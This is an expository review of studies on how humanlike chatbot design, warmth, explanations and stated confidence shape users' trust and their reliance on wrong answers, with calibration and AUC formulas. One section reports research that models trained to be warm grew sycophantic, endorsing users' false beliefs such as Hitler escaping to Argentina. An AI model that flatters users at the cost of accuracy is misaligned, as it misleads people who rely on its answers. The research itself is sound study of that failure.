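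Schimmelpfennig and colleagues changed several features of a chatbot at once. They first asked 1,100 people in ten countries to chat for about four minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on everyday subjects such as food. On a questionnaire, 75% gave the chatbot a high rating for consciousness. But when participants explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. More mentioned how well the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). The question about consciousness may have prompted a belief that few would otherwise have expressed.

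The researchers then built those features into a second experiment with 2,400 people, 400 in each of six countries. The most humanlike chatbot had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally, varied its speed, showed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least humanlike one had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. Participants knew that both were language models. Those who talked with the humanlike version rated it 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale and sent more messages (by 0.25 standard deviations).

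The researchers measured trust with a game for real rewards, in which participants chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. Participants entrusted almost exactly as many points to the humanlike version as to the other, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. Further tests ruled out a difference as large as 0.2 standard deviations, so the result is not just a failure to detect an effect of that size.

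On the main question, how humanlike the chatbot seemed, the full treatment had a clear effect in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan. This is a less clear pattern than in the paper's abstract, according to which humanlike design made people anthropomorphise more in every country. Brazilians said they trusted the more humanlike chatbot more. Japanese participants said they trusted it less when it had the humanlike appearance without the sociable manner. With only about 100 people per version in each country, these differences are worth following up but don't establish much.

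The game is good evidence that a friendly manner doesn't increase every kind of trust. But entrusting points to a partner depends mostly on expecting goodwill, whereas believing an answer also requires confidence in the partner's knowledge. You might expect a chatbot to play fair and still not take its advice on tax. The chat was also about favourite foods, so it didn't test whether people would believe a wrong answer. Participants' views of the chatbot's competence are more relevant to factual questions. They didn't think the humanlike version was any more intelligent or competent, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think this is why their trust didn't rise.

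### Warmth or competence?

If people trust a chatbot because it seems competent, a developer should be able to raise trust without making it seem more human. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues tested this in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (2026) by varying several qualities separately. The 115 participants, mostly about 20 years old, each had 18 interactions with a chatbot, for a total of more than 2,000. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed a Gemini model to show a low, medium or high degree of warmth and of competence. For the other 57, they varied two kinds of empathy: understanding what the user feels and seeming to share the feeling. Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales.

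| Quality raised from its lowest to its highest level | Change in how human it seemed | Change in rated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | No clear change | +2.3 points |
| Warmth | +1.3 points | +0.6 points |
| Understanding the user's feelings | +0.4 points | +0.5 points |
| Seeming to share the user's feelings | +0.5 points | No clear change |

Competence had by far the largest effect on trust (0.72 standard deviations by the researchers' measure) and no clear effect on how human the chatbot seemed. Appearing to share feelings made the chatbot seem more human but had no clear effect on trust, so people don't necessarily trust a more humanlike chatbot more.

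Warmth affected both, though its effect on trust was only about a quarter as large as that of competence. Nearly all of the effect came from the step between low and medium warmth, and adding more made no clear difference. People seem to have penalized a cold chatbot more than they were won over by a very warm one.

These ratings can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. The researchers told the chatbot how competent to appear. People were right to put more trust in the version that seemed more competent if it also gave better answers, but if it only sounded better, they made the mistake that critics of polished language worry about.

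Warmth might still matter more on personal topics, so Kadambi and colleagues assigned each participant one of four topics: biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. They report in their abstract that the personal topics strengthened the effects. But no difference between individual topics remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and each topic had only about 15 people in each half of the experiment. Whether a warm chatbot wins more trust on personal matters remains unclear.

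### Describing a model as humanlike

People also form ideas about chatbots from what others tell them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, researchers showed Americans either no video or a short one that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In the first experiment, with 470 people, those who saw the companion video credited the models with somewhat more mental capacities (an average of 2.8 on a seven-point scale, against 2.4 in the other groups). Yet they reported less trust in the models' output than people who had seen the tool video (4.3 against 4.8), perhaps because people expect a tool to work.

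Nine months later the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new people and added a test of reliance. For each of eight difficult questions, participants read a reply from a fictitious model called Theta and then chose between two possible answers. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For example, one reply said that you can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is completely banned.

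The companion video again raised beliefs about mental capacities, but it didn't noticeably change how often people gave the same answer as Theta. They did so 77% of the time after the companion video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 76% after no video. They agreed with about 80% of its wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, a gap that could be due to chance. People can thus rely heavily on wrong answers without believing that a mind produced them.

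The one effect of the machine video was that people who watched it agreed with fewer of the self-contradictory replies, 57% compared with 62% across all the groups. Those replies were right as often as the others, so the extra caution couldn't by itself improve anyone's score. But a contradiction is normally a good reason to check a reply, so this is some evidence that thinking of a chatbot as a machine helps people read it more critically.

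Critics of anthropomorphic language often object to milder wording, such as saying that a model "thinks". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied 815 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Most of the participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest what to buy or watch. One version of the text said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other replaced this phrase with "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants gave their views on issues such as who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether it will replace doctors and whether safety testing works.

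Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses fit the data. A Bayes factor of five in favour of no effect means the data are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it does. When the researchers combined the two technologies, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect and the other was inconclusive. The evidence was less conclusive for language models alone. Seven measures favoured no effect, one weakly favoured an effect and five were inconclusive.

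The researchers gave another group articles warning of catastrophe, to check whether a few pages could change anybody's mind about AI at all. Those readers came to see AI's effect on society much less favourably, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. The questions could therefore detect a large shift in opinion, though they might have missed a small one.

Hou and colleagues' result is evidence against the claim that anthropomorphic wording in a single sitting substantially changes what people think about AI in general. But nobody in the experiment talked with a chatbot or had to decide whether to believe an answer. A reader who is unmoved by the word "think" in an article may still respond when a chatbot writes "I'm so sorry you're going through this". Someone's view on whether AI will replace teachers is also weak evidence of whether they will accept a painkiller dose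 that a chatbot suggests.

What people hear about a chatbot may matter more when they are about to use it. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) told participants different things about the same chatbot before they talked with it. This could change how trustworthy, empathetic and effective participants found the chatbot. However, these are only ratings of trust, and the companion study suggests that people's beliefs about a model can change without affecting how often they follow it.

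### Feelings and advice

Many people's main worry about humanlike chatbots is that users will believe they are conscious or have feelings. In the population quiz by Colombatto and colleagues, people who more strongly believed that ChatGPT was conscious tended to trust it more in general (a correlation of 0.25, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one), but they did not tend to follow its advice more (−0.10). The data were about 50 times as likely if this belief had no link with following advice as if it had a positive one.

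Similarly, the more often people used companion apps such as Replika, the more consciousness they attributed to ChatGPT, but the less of its advice they took. If believing a chatbot is conscious made people defer to it, frequent users of these apps should have been among the most deferential.

Colombatto and colleagues found only a correlation between seeing a chatbot as intelligent and taking its advice, but Kadambi and colleagues changed how a chatbot behaved and found that competence raised trust while shared feeling did not. Given both results, it is fairly unlikely that people trust a chatbot's factual answers because they think it has feelings.

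### Warm answers that are wrong

A warm manner could still affect which answers people accept. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested this most directly. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was either warm or neutral. For each person, the chatbot answered three randomly chosen questions correctly and the other three incorrectly. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito. Participants could look things up.

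When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one, which is misplaced reliance in the strict sense. Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, so warmth doesn't seem to have worked mainly by discouraging checking.

The experiment is fairly small for such an important result, with about 600 judgements of wrong answers spread over only six questions. Participants earned ten pence for each question they answered, so they had little reason to answer carefully. Earlier findings are also mixed. Yazan and colleagues cite a study by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its guidance was worse. But they also cite work by Xiao and colleagues in which warmth made a chatbot seem less risky without making people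 more willing to accept it. In the quiz by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, politeness made people less likely to accept a chatbot's errors. Warmth probably leads some people to accept wrong answers, but nobody yet has a reliable estimate of how many.

Yazan and colleagues fixed in advance how often both chatbots were wrong. In a real chatbot, making the answers warmer may also make them less accurate. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) collected 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations and instructed GPT-4o to make each one warmer without changing its meaning or facts. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared them with the original models on trivia, common misconceptions, disinformation and medical questions.

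The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm models had higher error rates on every task, with increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. The gap also depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| A remark expressing sadness | 11.9 |
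| A remark expressing admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotional remark | 12.1 |

In an example from the University of Oxford's press release, a user asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina and added that they thought he had. The original model replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm model called the subject an "intriguing piece of history" and said that declassified documents supported the idea.

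The press release says that warm models made 10% to 30% more mistakes, but the paper's abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 percentage points, which is much larger. For example, if an error rate goes from 10% to 20%, it rises by 10 percentage points, but the number of mistakes doubles. The averages in the paper's results are the best guide. The warm models were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often on plain questions, and their mistakes rose by about 60% on average relative to the original error rates.

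Retraining can damage a model whatever the style, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies rewritten to be cold and direct. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, with between 3 points more errors and 13 points fewer. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest got worse at general knowledge. Warmth training therefore seems to have made the models less likely to say something unwelcome, rather than erasing much of their knowledge.

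People show the same tendency when they soften bad news or tell white lies to keep a relationship pleasant, and Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that models learn it from human writing. A kind friend may therefore not be the best judge of your novel. Still, a person's warmth is some evidence of goodwill, which is one of the things listeners look for when deciding whom to believe.

Warm answers from these models were more likely to be wrong than answers from the originals. Suppose you use two models equally often, and they differ only in their warmth training. Out of 100 questions each, the original gets 80 right and the warm one gets 73, which is roughly the average gap on plain questions. The warm model then supplies 73 of the 153 right answers (48%) and 27 of the 47 wrong ones (57%). Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a ratio of about 0.8. In the earlier example, polish was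 useless as a cue because its ratio was almost one. A ratio below one means that a reader who takes warmth as a sign of reliability will do worse than one who ignores it.

This calculation applies to two versions of the same model, so it doesn't show that the friendliest chatbot on the market is the least accurate. A company with a very accurate model may also have made it friendly. The five models date from 2024. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, had weaker and less consistent effects. Ibrahim and colleagues think developers might avoid the trade-off by training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement. They didn't test readers, so their paper shows that warm models can be less reliable but not that people trust them more.

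If both findings hold, their effects multiply, so two modest effects can produce a considerable one. Suppose a neutral chatbot errs on 20% of questions and its users accept 60% of the errors, so that it misleads them on 12% of questions. If a warm version errs on 27% and its users accept 65% of the errors, it misleads them on about 18%, or roughly one and a half times as many. The acceptance rates are invented for illustration.

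### How far the measures come apart

People's stated trust in a chatbot only roughly predicts how much they rely on it. In Colombatto and colleagues' quiz, stated trust in ChatGPT's advice on the task had a correlation of 0.58 with how often people took the advice, which means the two measures shared about a third of their variation (the square of the correlation). For general trust in ChatGPT, the correlation was 0.41 and the share about a sixth. Colombatto and colleagues also cite earlier research by Kulms and Kopp, in which a humanlike appearance affected people's stated trust more than their behavior.

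Misplaced reliance is even harder to infer from the other measures. Suppose a chatbot's warmth leads people to accept 65% of its wrong answers instead of 60%, but doesn't affect how many right answers they accept. If the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, the share of all answers that people accept rises by only half a percentage point. A company that tracked how often users followed its chatbot's advice would barely notice the change, although users would be acting on one-twelfth more wrong answers.

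Blaming a chatbot's warmth for misplaced trust is therefore reasonable, but the case against humanlike design in general is weak. In one experiment, a voice made information seem more accurate, and in another, a name and a chatty style made people write more, but neither tested whether people followed more wrong answers. Beliefs about a chatbot's mind or feelings did even less to make people follow it.

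These experiments could still underestimate the problem, because they mostly compare one chatbot with another. Yazan and colleagues cite work by Anderl and colleagues in which people found information more credible, and were worse at spotting its inaccuracies, when it came in a conversation rather than as static text such as a Wikipedia article. If conversation itself causes most of the effect, even the version with the robot emoji produces most of it.

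## Can readers tell a right answer from a wrong one?

Users have to decide which of a chatbot's answers to act on, whether it has a friendly name or a robot emoji. Trusting all the answers too much is a failure of calibration, which is a different problem from a failure of discrimination, the inability to tell good answers from bad ones. Researchers measure the two with separate formulas.

### Two formulas

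To measure calibration, researchers group the answers into bins by how confident the reader was, such as 0–20%, 20–40% and so on. In each bin they compare the reader's average confidence with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

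Here $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, $\text{conf}(B_m)$ the average confidence in that bin, and $\text{acc}(B_m)$ the share of its answers that were right. The best possible score is 0.

For discrimination, researchers take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer and count how often the reader was more confident in the right one. The result is the area under the curve (AUC), so called because it is also the area under a certain graph:

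$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{N_{\text{right}}\,N_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}I(C_i>C_j)$$

$C_i$ is the confidence in a right answer and $C_j$ the confidence in a wrong one. $I$ is 1 if the right answer got the higher confidence, 0 if the wrong one did, and usually 0.5 if they tied. Someone who always has more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones scores 1, and someone who guesses scores about 0.5.

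Suppose Ana and Ben rate the same five answers, three of which are right.

| Answer | Ana's confidence | Ben's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 99% |
| Right | 60% | 95% |
| Wrong | 60% | 90% |
| Right | 60% | 85% |
| Wrong | 60% | 81% |

Ana's calibration is perfect, because she is 60% confident in every answer and 60% of the answers are right. But every pair is a tie, so her AUC is 0.5. Ben's ratings all fall in the top bin and average 90%, which gives him an ECE of 0.30. Yet he was more confident in the right answer in five of the six pairs, for an AUC of 0.83. If each has time to look up three answers, Ben can catch both errors by checking the three he is least sure of, while Ana has to pick at random.

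Ben is also easier to help than Ana, because shifting every rating by the same amount would help him but not her. If he subtracted 30 points from each rating, his average would match the facts, and his AUC would stay the same because it depends only on the order of the ratings.

### What models' probabilities reveal and readers miss

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, applied both measures to readers and to the models themselves. Nature Machine Intelligence published the study in 2025. It tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an early Google model, on multiple-choice questions in ten subjects, and GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, on trivia questions. The 301 participants all lived in the United States.

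The researchers measured the model's confidence on a multiple-choice question by taking the probability it gave to each of the letters A to D and scaling the four to add up to one. If C had the highest probability, at 0.46, the model's answer was C and its confidence was 0.46. Trivia questions have no fixed list of options, so the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence.

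The researchers then had the model explain its answer. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Participants never saw the model's probabilities, so they could rely only on the text and what they already knew.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
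| Model confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Readers, default explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Readers, wording matched to model confidence | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| **AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readers, default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Readers, wording matched to model confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the models gave the right one a higher probability at least three times in four. Readers of the default explanations favoured the right one about six times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance. With GPT-4o mini, readers' calibration was almost as good as the model's, but they were no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones than other readers were with the older models.

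On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by being too confident. This may exaggerate how much people overrate chatbots in ordinary use, because the researchers included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A reader who expected it to be right 85% of the time would have had a fair idea of its general ability but still looked badly overconfident. It is harder to explain by the choice of questions why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since AUC, which measures that ability, doesn't depend on guessing the model's average accuracy.

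The default explanations also differed somewhat from what a chatbot user sees. The researchers gave the model its answer and asked it to explain that answer, which encourages a one-sided explanation. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in ordinary chats. Once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it, even if the answer itself had a low probability.

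### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second set of experiments, 179 of the participants read explanations in nine styles. The model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, in either a long explanation, a short one, or a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34.

Readers were more confident when the model said it was sure, and also when its explanation was longer. But a longer explanation, a hundred words of physics or history, apparently didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the question and answer, and the data favoured no real difference.

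Both figures are lower than the figure of about 0.59 for default explanations, probably because the researchers assigned the styles regardless of the model's confidence. Readers who trusted "I am sure" were therefore relying on a phrase unrelated to how confident the model was.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot whose wording conveys its confidence by keeping only the ratings in which the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, they matched "not sure" to probabilities up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" to those from 0.65 to 0.75, and "sure" to those above 0.75. Among these ratings, calibration improved, and the gap in AUC between readers and the model was a third to two thirds smaller.

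These results are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the cut-off points that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5's readers was 0.65 instead of 0.69, still above 0.59. On the other hand, no participant ever used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence, and people who did might learn to take its phrases more seriously.

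Matching the wording helped participants sort right answers from wrong ones, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. After rating each of the model's multiple-choice answers, participants gave their own, and 82% of the time they chose the same option as the model. Across both sets of experiments, they were about as accurate as the model (51% against 52% for GPT-3.5, and 45% against 47% for PaLM 2). When they chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

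That 39% is well below the models' usual accuracy, so participants had overridden some of the weaker answers, but they had nothing better to replace them with. Someone who doubts that C is right still has to choose between A, B and D. Outside the laboratory, the same person could look the answer up, so knowing which answers to doubt would be useful.

### Newer models

All three models are very old now. The closest repeat on a newer model is Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati's *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). They showed high school graduates DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, few of which the participants could solve themselves. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

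| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The share of correct judgements equals the AUC when judgements are yes-or-no and there are equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The figures in the last column can therefore be compared with the AUC of 0.59 to 0.60 that Steyvers and colleagues found, and they are no higher.

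Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this less strongly than the abstract suggests. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than those who saw only the answer, but no more wrong ones. Each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that no kind of explanation helped people do much better than guessing.

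Those participants couldn't have checked the physics, but in a small study of GPT-5, the errors could be found by reading the answers alone. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 professionals 15 of the model's answers to critical thinking questions. In seven answers, the researchers had changed the conclusion but left the reasoning alone, so the reasoning no longer supported it. Participants correctly accepted 71% to 81% of the sound answers, depending on length, but caught only 25% of the faulty ones when these were short, 54% when they were of medium length and 31% when they were long. The advantage of medium length may come from the particular questions, since only seven faulty answers were spread over the three lengths. A lack of information is a less plausible explanation for these missed errors.

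A model's explanation can also help people find its mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. People who saw only the model's answer agreed with 63% of its correct answers and corrected 28% of its wrong ones. With the model's explanation, the figures rose to 89% and 48%, which still left more than half of the errors uncorrected. Explanations may have helped more here than with physics exam questions because LSAT questions contain most of what a reader needs to test an argument.

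### How well a model's own signal works

If a chatbot displayed its probabilities, readers could at best separate its right answers from its wrong ones as well as those probabilities do, which is far from perfectly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviewed studies of how well various confidence signals make this separation on factual questions. The AUC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

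In one simulation, a model gets 25% of its answers wrong. Its confidence is well calibrated but separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.71. To cut the error rate to 5%, its developer has it decline to answer whenever its confidence is low. Many right answers have the same middling confidence as the wrong ones, so the model also withholds 52% of its right answers. Out of 100 questions, it answers 36 correctly instead of 75. With an AUC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28% of its right answers, and the loss falls below 5% only at an AUC of about 0.95.

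Yona and colleagues suspect that models may never separate truth from error perfectly, and that developers have reduced errors mainly by teaching models more facts. Some newer models do decline to answer far more readily, as Gemini 4 Argon did on AA-Omniscience, but that alone doesn't show how many right answers it withheld. If it withheld few, the limit on how well models can separate truth from error is higher than the older studies imply.

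The ceiling exists partly because the probability a model assigns to a piece of text depends on its phrasing as well as its truth. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), correct answers in somebody else's wording mostly got lower probabilities than the model's own wrong answers. The probabilities separated the same correct answers well from random wrong ones. A model's own errors therefore get an advantage in probability similar to the one easily read statements had with Reber and Schwarz's students.

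Users can't normally see these probabilities, but they can ask a chatbot how sure it is. The reply is usually less informative. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for ratings on a labelled scale. The ratings were better at predicting whether the model would give its answer to the user than whether the answer was right. Kumaran found the same pattern in four models that reason before answering.

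Results for more recent models vary with the task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested models' stated confidence on a narrow problem, working out an author's age. The correlation between confidence and being right was only 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tended to state higher confidence when it was wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found more encouraging calibration errors of about 0.07 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.09 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most accurate model in the test, but the error was 0.34 for the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A user who reads "90% sure" would therefore need to know which model wrote it and what kind of question it was answering.

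### Readers who are looking for errors

People might do better if finding errors were their job. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes three rounds of testing at the University of Aveiro in Portugal. Three members of the research team evaluated answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. Two more evaluated the same answers and then analysed their colleagues' comments.

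The evaluators overlooked some obvious mistakes. Le Chat, a French chatbot, recommended three cherry blossom festivals for a trip to Japan that could only take place in mid-May, and mentioned only at the end that the blossom is usually over by then. The evaluators rarely reported such irrelevant material. In the last round, the team asked about things that didn't exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but then listed changes that UNESCO had made in the field, which the researchers considered speculative and misleading. None of the three evaluators objected. They tended to give credit for long answers and many references, even when the references were irrelevant or the links didn't work.

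Oliveira and colleagues conclude that people notice fewer errors as answers become more fluent and plausible. Their study illustrates this more than it establishes it. They didn't measure plausibility separately or vary it while keeping the errors the same. The questions and the evaluation form changed from round to round, a copying mistake removed the citations from the first round, and the evaluators and analysts all reported being overwhelmed by the work. The evaluators were also just three colleagues from one research group, too few to represent readers in general. But they were academics who study the effects of generative AI and knew they were judging its answers, so most users probably miss at least as many errors.

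### Bias or missing information?

If bias were the main reason people struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones, they should do badly even with a good signal of which answers are right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this with AI advisers that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right advice from wrong. Participants were right about 55% of the time on their own.

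| AUC of the adviser's confidence | Participants' accuracy after advice |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.76 | 69% |
| 0.89 | 73% |
| 0.99 | 78% |

People evidently do use an adviser's confidence when it is informative. An adviser that was right only 55% of the time, but whose confidence had an AUC of 0.99, also brought their accuracy to 78%. But they didn't use that confidence perfectly. Someone who followed the best adviser whenever it was confident, and otherwise kept their own answer, would have scored about 84%, assuming their own answers were as accurate on the questions where they kept them as on the rest.

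The second row suggests that displaying a model's confidence would do little to solve the problem. Its AUC of 0.76 is about what Steyvers and colleagues found in their models, and it raised people's accuracy by only two points over uninformative confidence. The benefit should be larger for people who can look up the doubtful answers.

Steyvers and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate of why readers had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. Averaged over the three models, readers had an AUC of about 0.60, which is 0.40 short of perfect. Matching the wording to the model's confidence recovered about 0.08 of that. Those readers were still about 0.08 below the AUC of the model's own probabilities. They may have lost some of this by misusing the wording, but three phrases also can't convey a whole scale of probabilities. No honest wording based on the model's probabilities could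 recover the remaining 0.24. By this estimate, missing information accounts for most of the shortfall, and readers' misuse of the wording for about a fifth at most.

This division applies to questions that readers can't check. When GPT-5's conclusion contradicted its reasoning, the contradiction was visible in the answer, but most readers of the short and long answers still missed it. That looks much more like inattention or misplaced trust than an inability to check.

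Bias also accounts for more of the overestimation. Readers became more confident when an explanation was longer, although length was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

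## Do experience, stakes and expertise correct the error?

A participant in an experiment usually has only a short time with a model, whereas a regular user has months to find out what it gets right. A track record is the cue most likely to make up for the others, because it depends on whether a chatbot's answers are correct, not on how they sound. But users can't test a chatbot on everything, so they have to guess how it will do on the next question from the answers they have been able to check.

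### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this guesswork the human generalization function. They write it as

$$b(x\mid x',f)$$

which is a person's belief that model $f$ will answer question $x$ correctly, once the person has seen its answer to another question, $x'$.

To measure it, the researchers asked people how likely an unnamed model was to get a question right, then showed them a model's answer to a different question and let them revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models. In a pilot survey, most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, since a correct answer about a sitcom is little evidence of a model's skill at arithmetic. They therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change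 people's estimates, and used more of those. They collected 18,972 examples.

People generalized in fairly regular ways. BERT predicted whether a person's belief would change with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a simple rule based only on whether the earlier answer was right. It also predicted that wrong answers would change beliefs more often than right ones (46% against 32%). For example, people doubt a model's chemistry after it gets an easy question about colours wrong, but a right answer does little to raise their confidence in it.

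Llama 2 correctly answered an economics question about the marginal propensity to consume, the share of any extra income that people spend, but then failed a sum that used only small whole numbers. People who saw the correct economics answer had become more confident that it would get the sum right. That would be a sensible way to judge a person, since someone who can work out the marginal propensity to consume can presumably also add and subtract.

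Because of such inferences, a more capable model can give worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each type. The user soon finds that the weaker model can do only arithmetic, gives it only the arithmetic questions, and gets 100 right answers and no wrong ones. After seeing the stronger model solve the hardest problems, the user gives it all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user would have been better off with the weaker model.

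Their evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. They compared eight models by how well people's expectations would match what each could do. GPT-4 came first (0.569) when right and wrong answers counted equally, and last (0.379) when mistakes counted so heavily that a user would need to be 99% sure before relying on an answer. But the top score at that setting was only 0.392, for the much weaker Alpaca. The score there is roughly how much people doubt a model, on average, on the questions it gets wrong, so they would have trusted GPT-4's errors only a percentage point or two more than Alpaca's. The beliefs were also BERT's estimates for random pairs of questions, most of which don't change anybody's mind. The comparison suggests that GPT-4's greater ability didn't help people know when to doubt its answers, but not that it made them much worse at it.

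### Expecting machines to struggle where people do

In *Human Learning about AI*, the economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose that people interpret a model's successes and failures by assuming that what is hard for people is also hard for the model. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 and a group of people 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT got 82% right and the people 67%, but it was no more likely to fail on the problems that people found hard.

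Other participants then earned money for predicting how either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person had done. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of a person's chance of success by about 6.5 points and of ChatGPT's by about 3.2. They evidently knew that ChatGPT differed from a person, but they still adjusted about half as much for it as for a person, when the right adjustment was about zero. Seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem also lowered their expectations more than seeing it fail a hard one.

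People can keep this habit even after a lot of practice. In another experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the "blue" problems and 23% of the "green" ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was to give blue problems to humans and green ones to the AI. This would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 66% for giving everything to the AI.

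After all 60 rounds, 34% of participants who worked with an AI that had a name and a typewriter effect still chose to give it everything, and only 55% chose the best policy. When the researchers presented the AI as a "black box", 15% gave it everything and 73% chose the best policy. Each group had fewer than 60 people, but the result suggests that humanlike design has a drawback that experiments on trust would miss. A name may lead people to expect a human pattern of strengths and weaknesses without making them trust an AI more overall.

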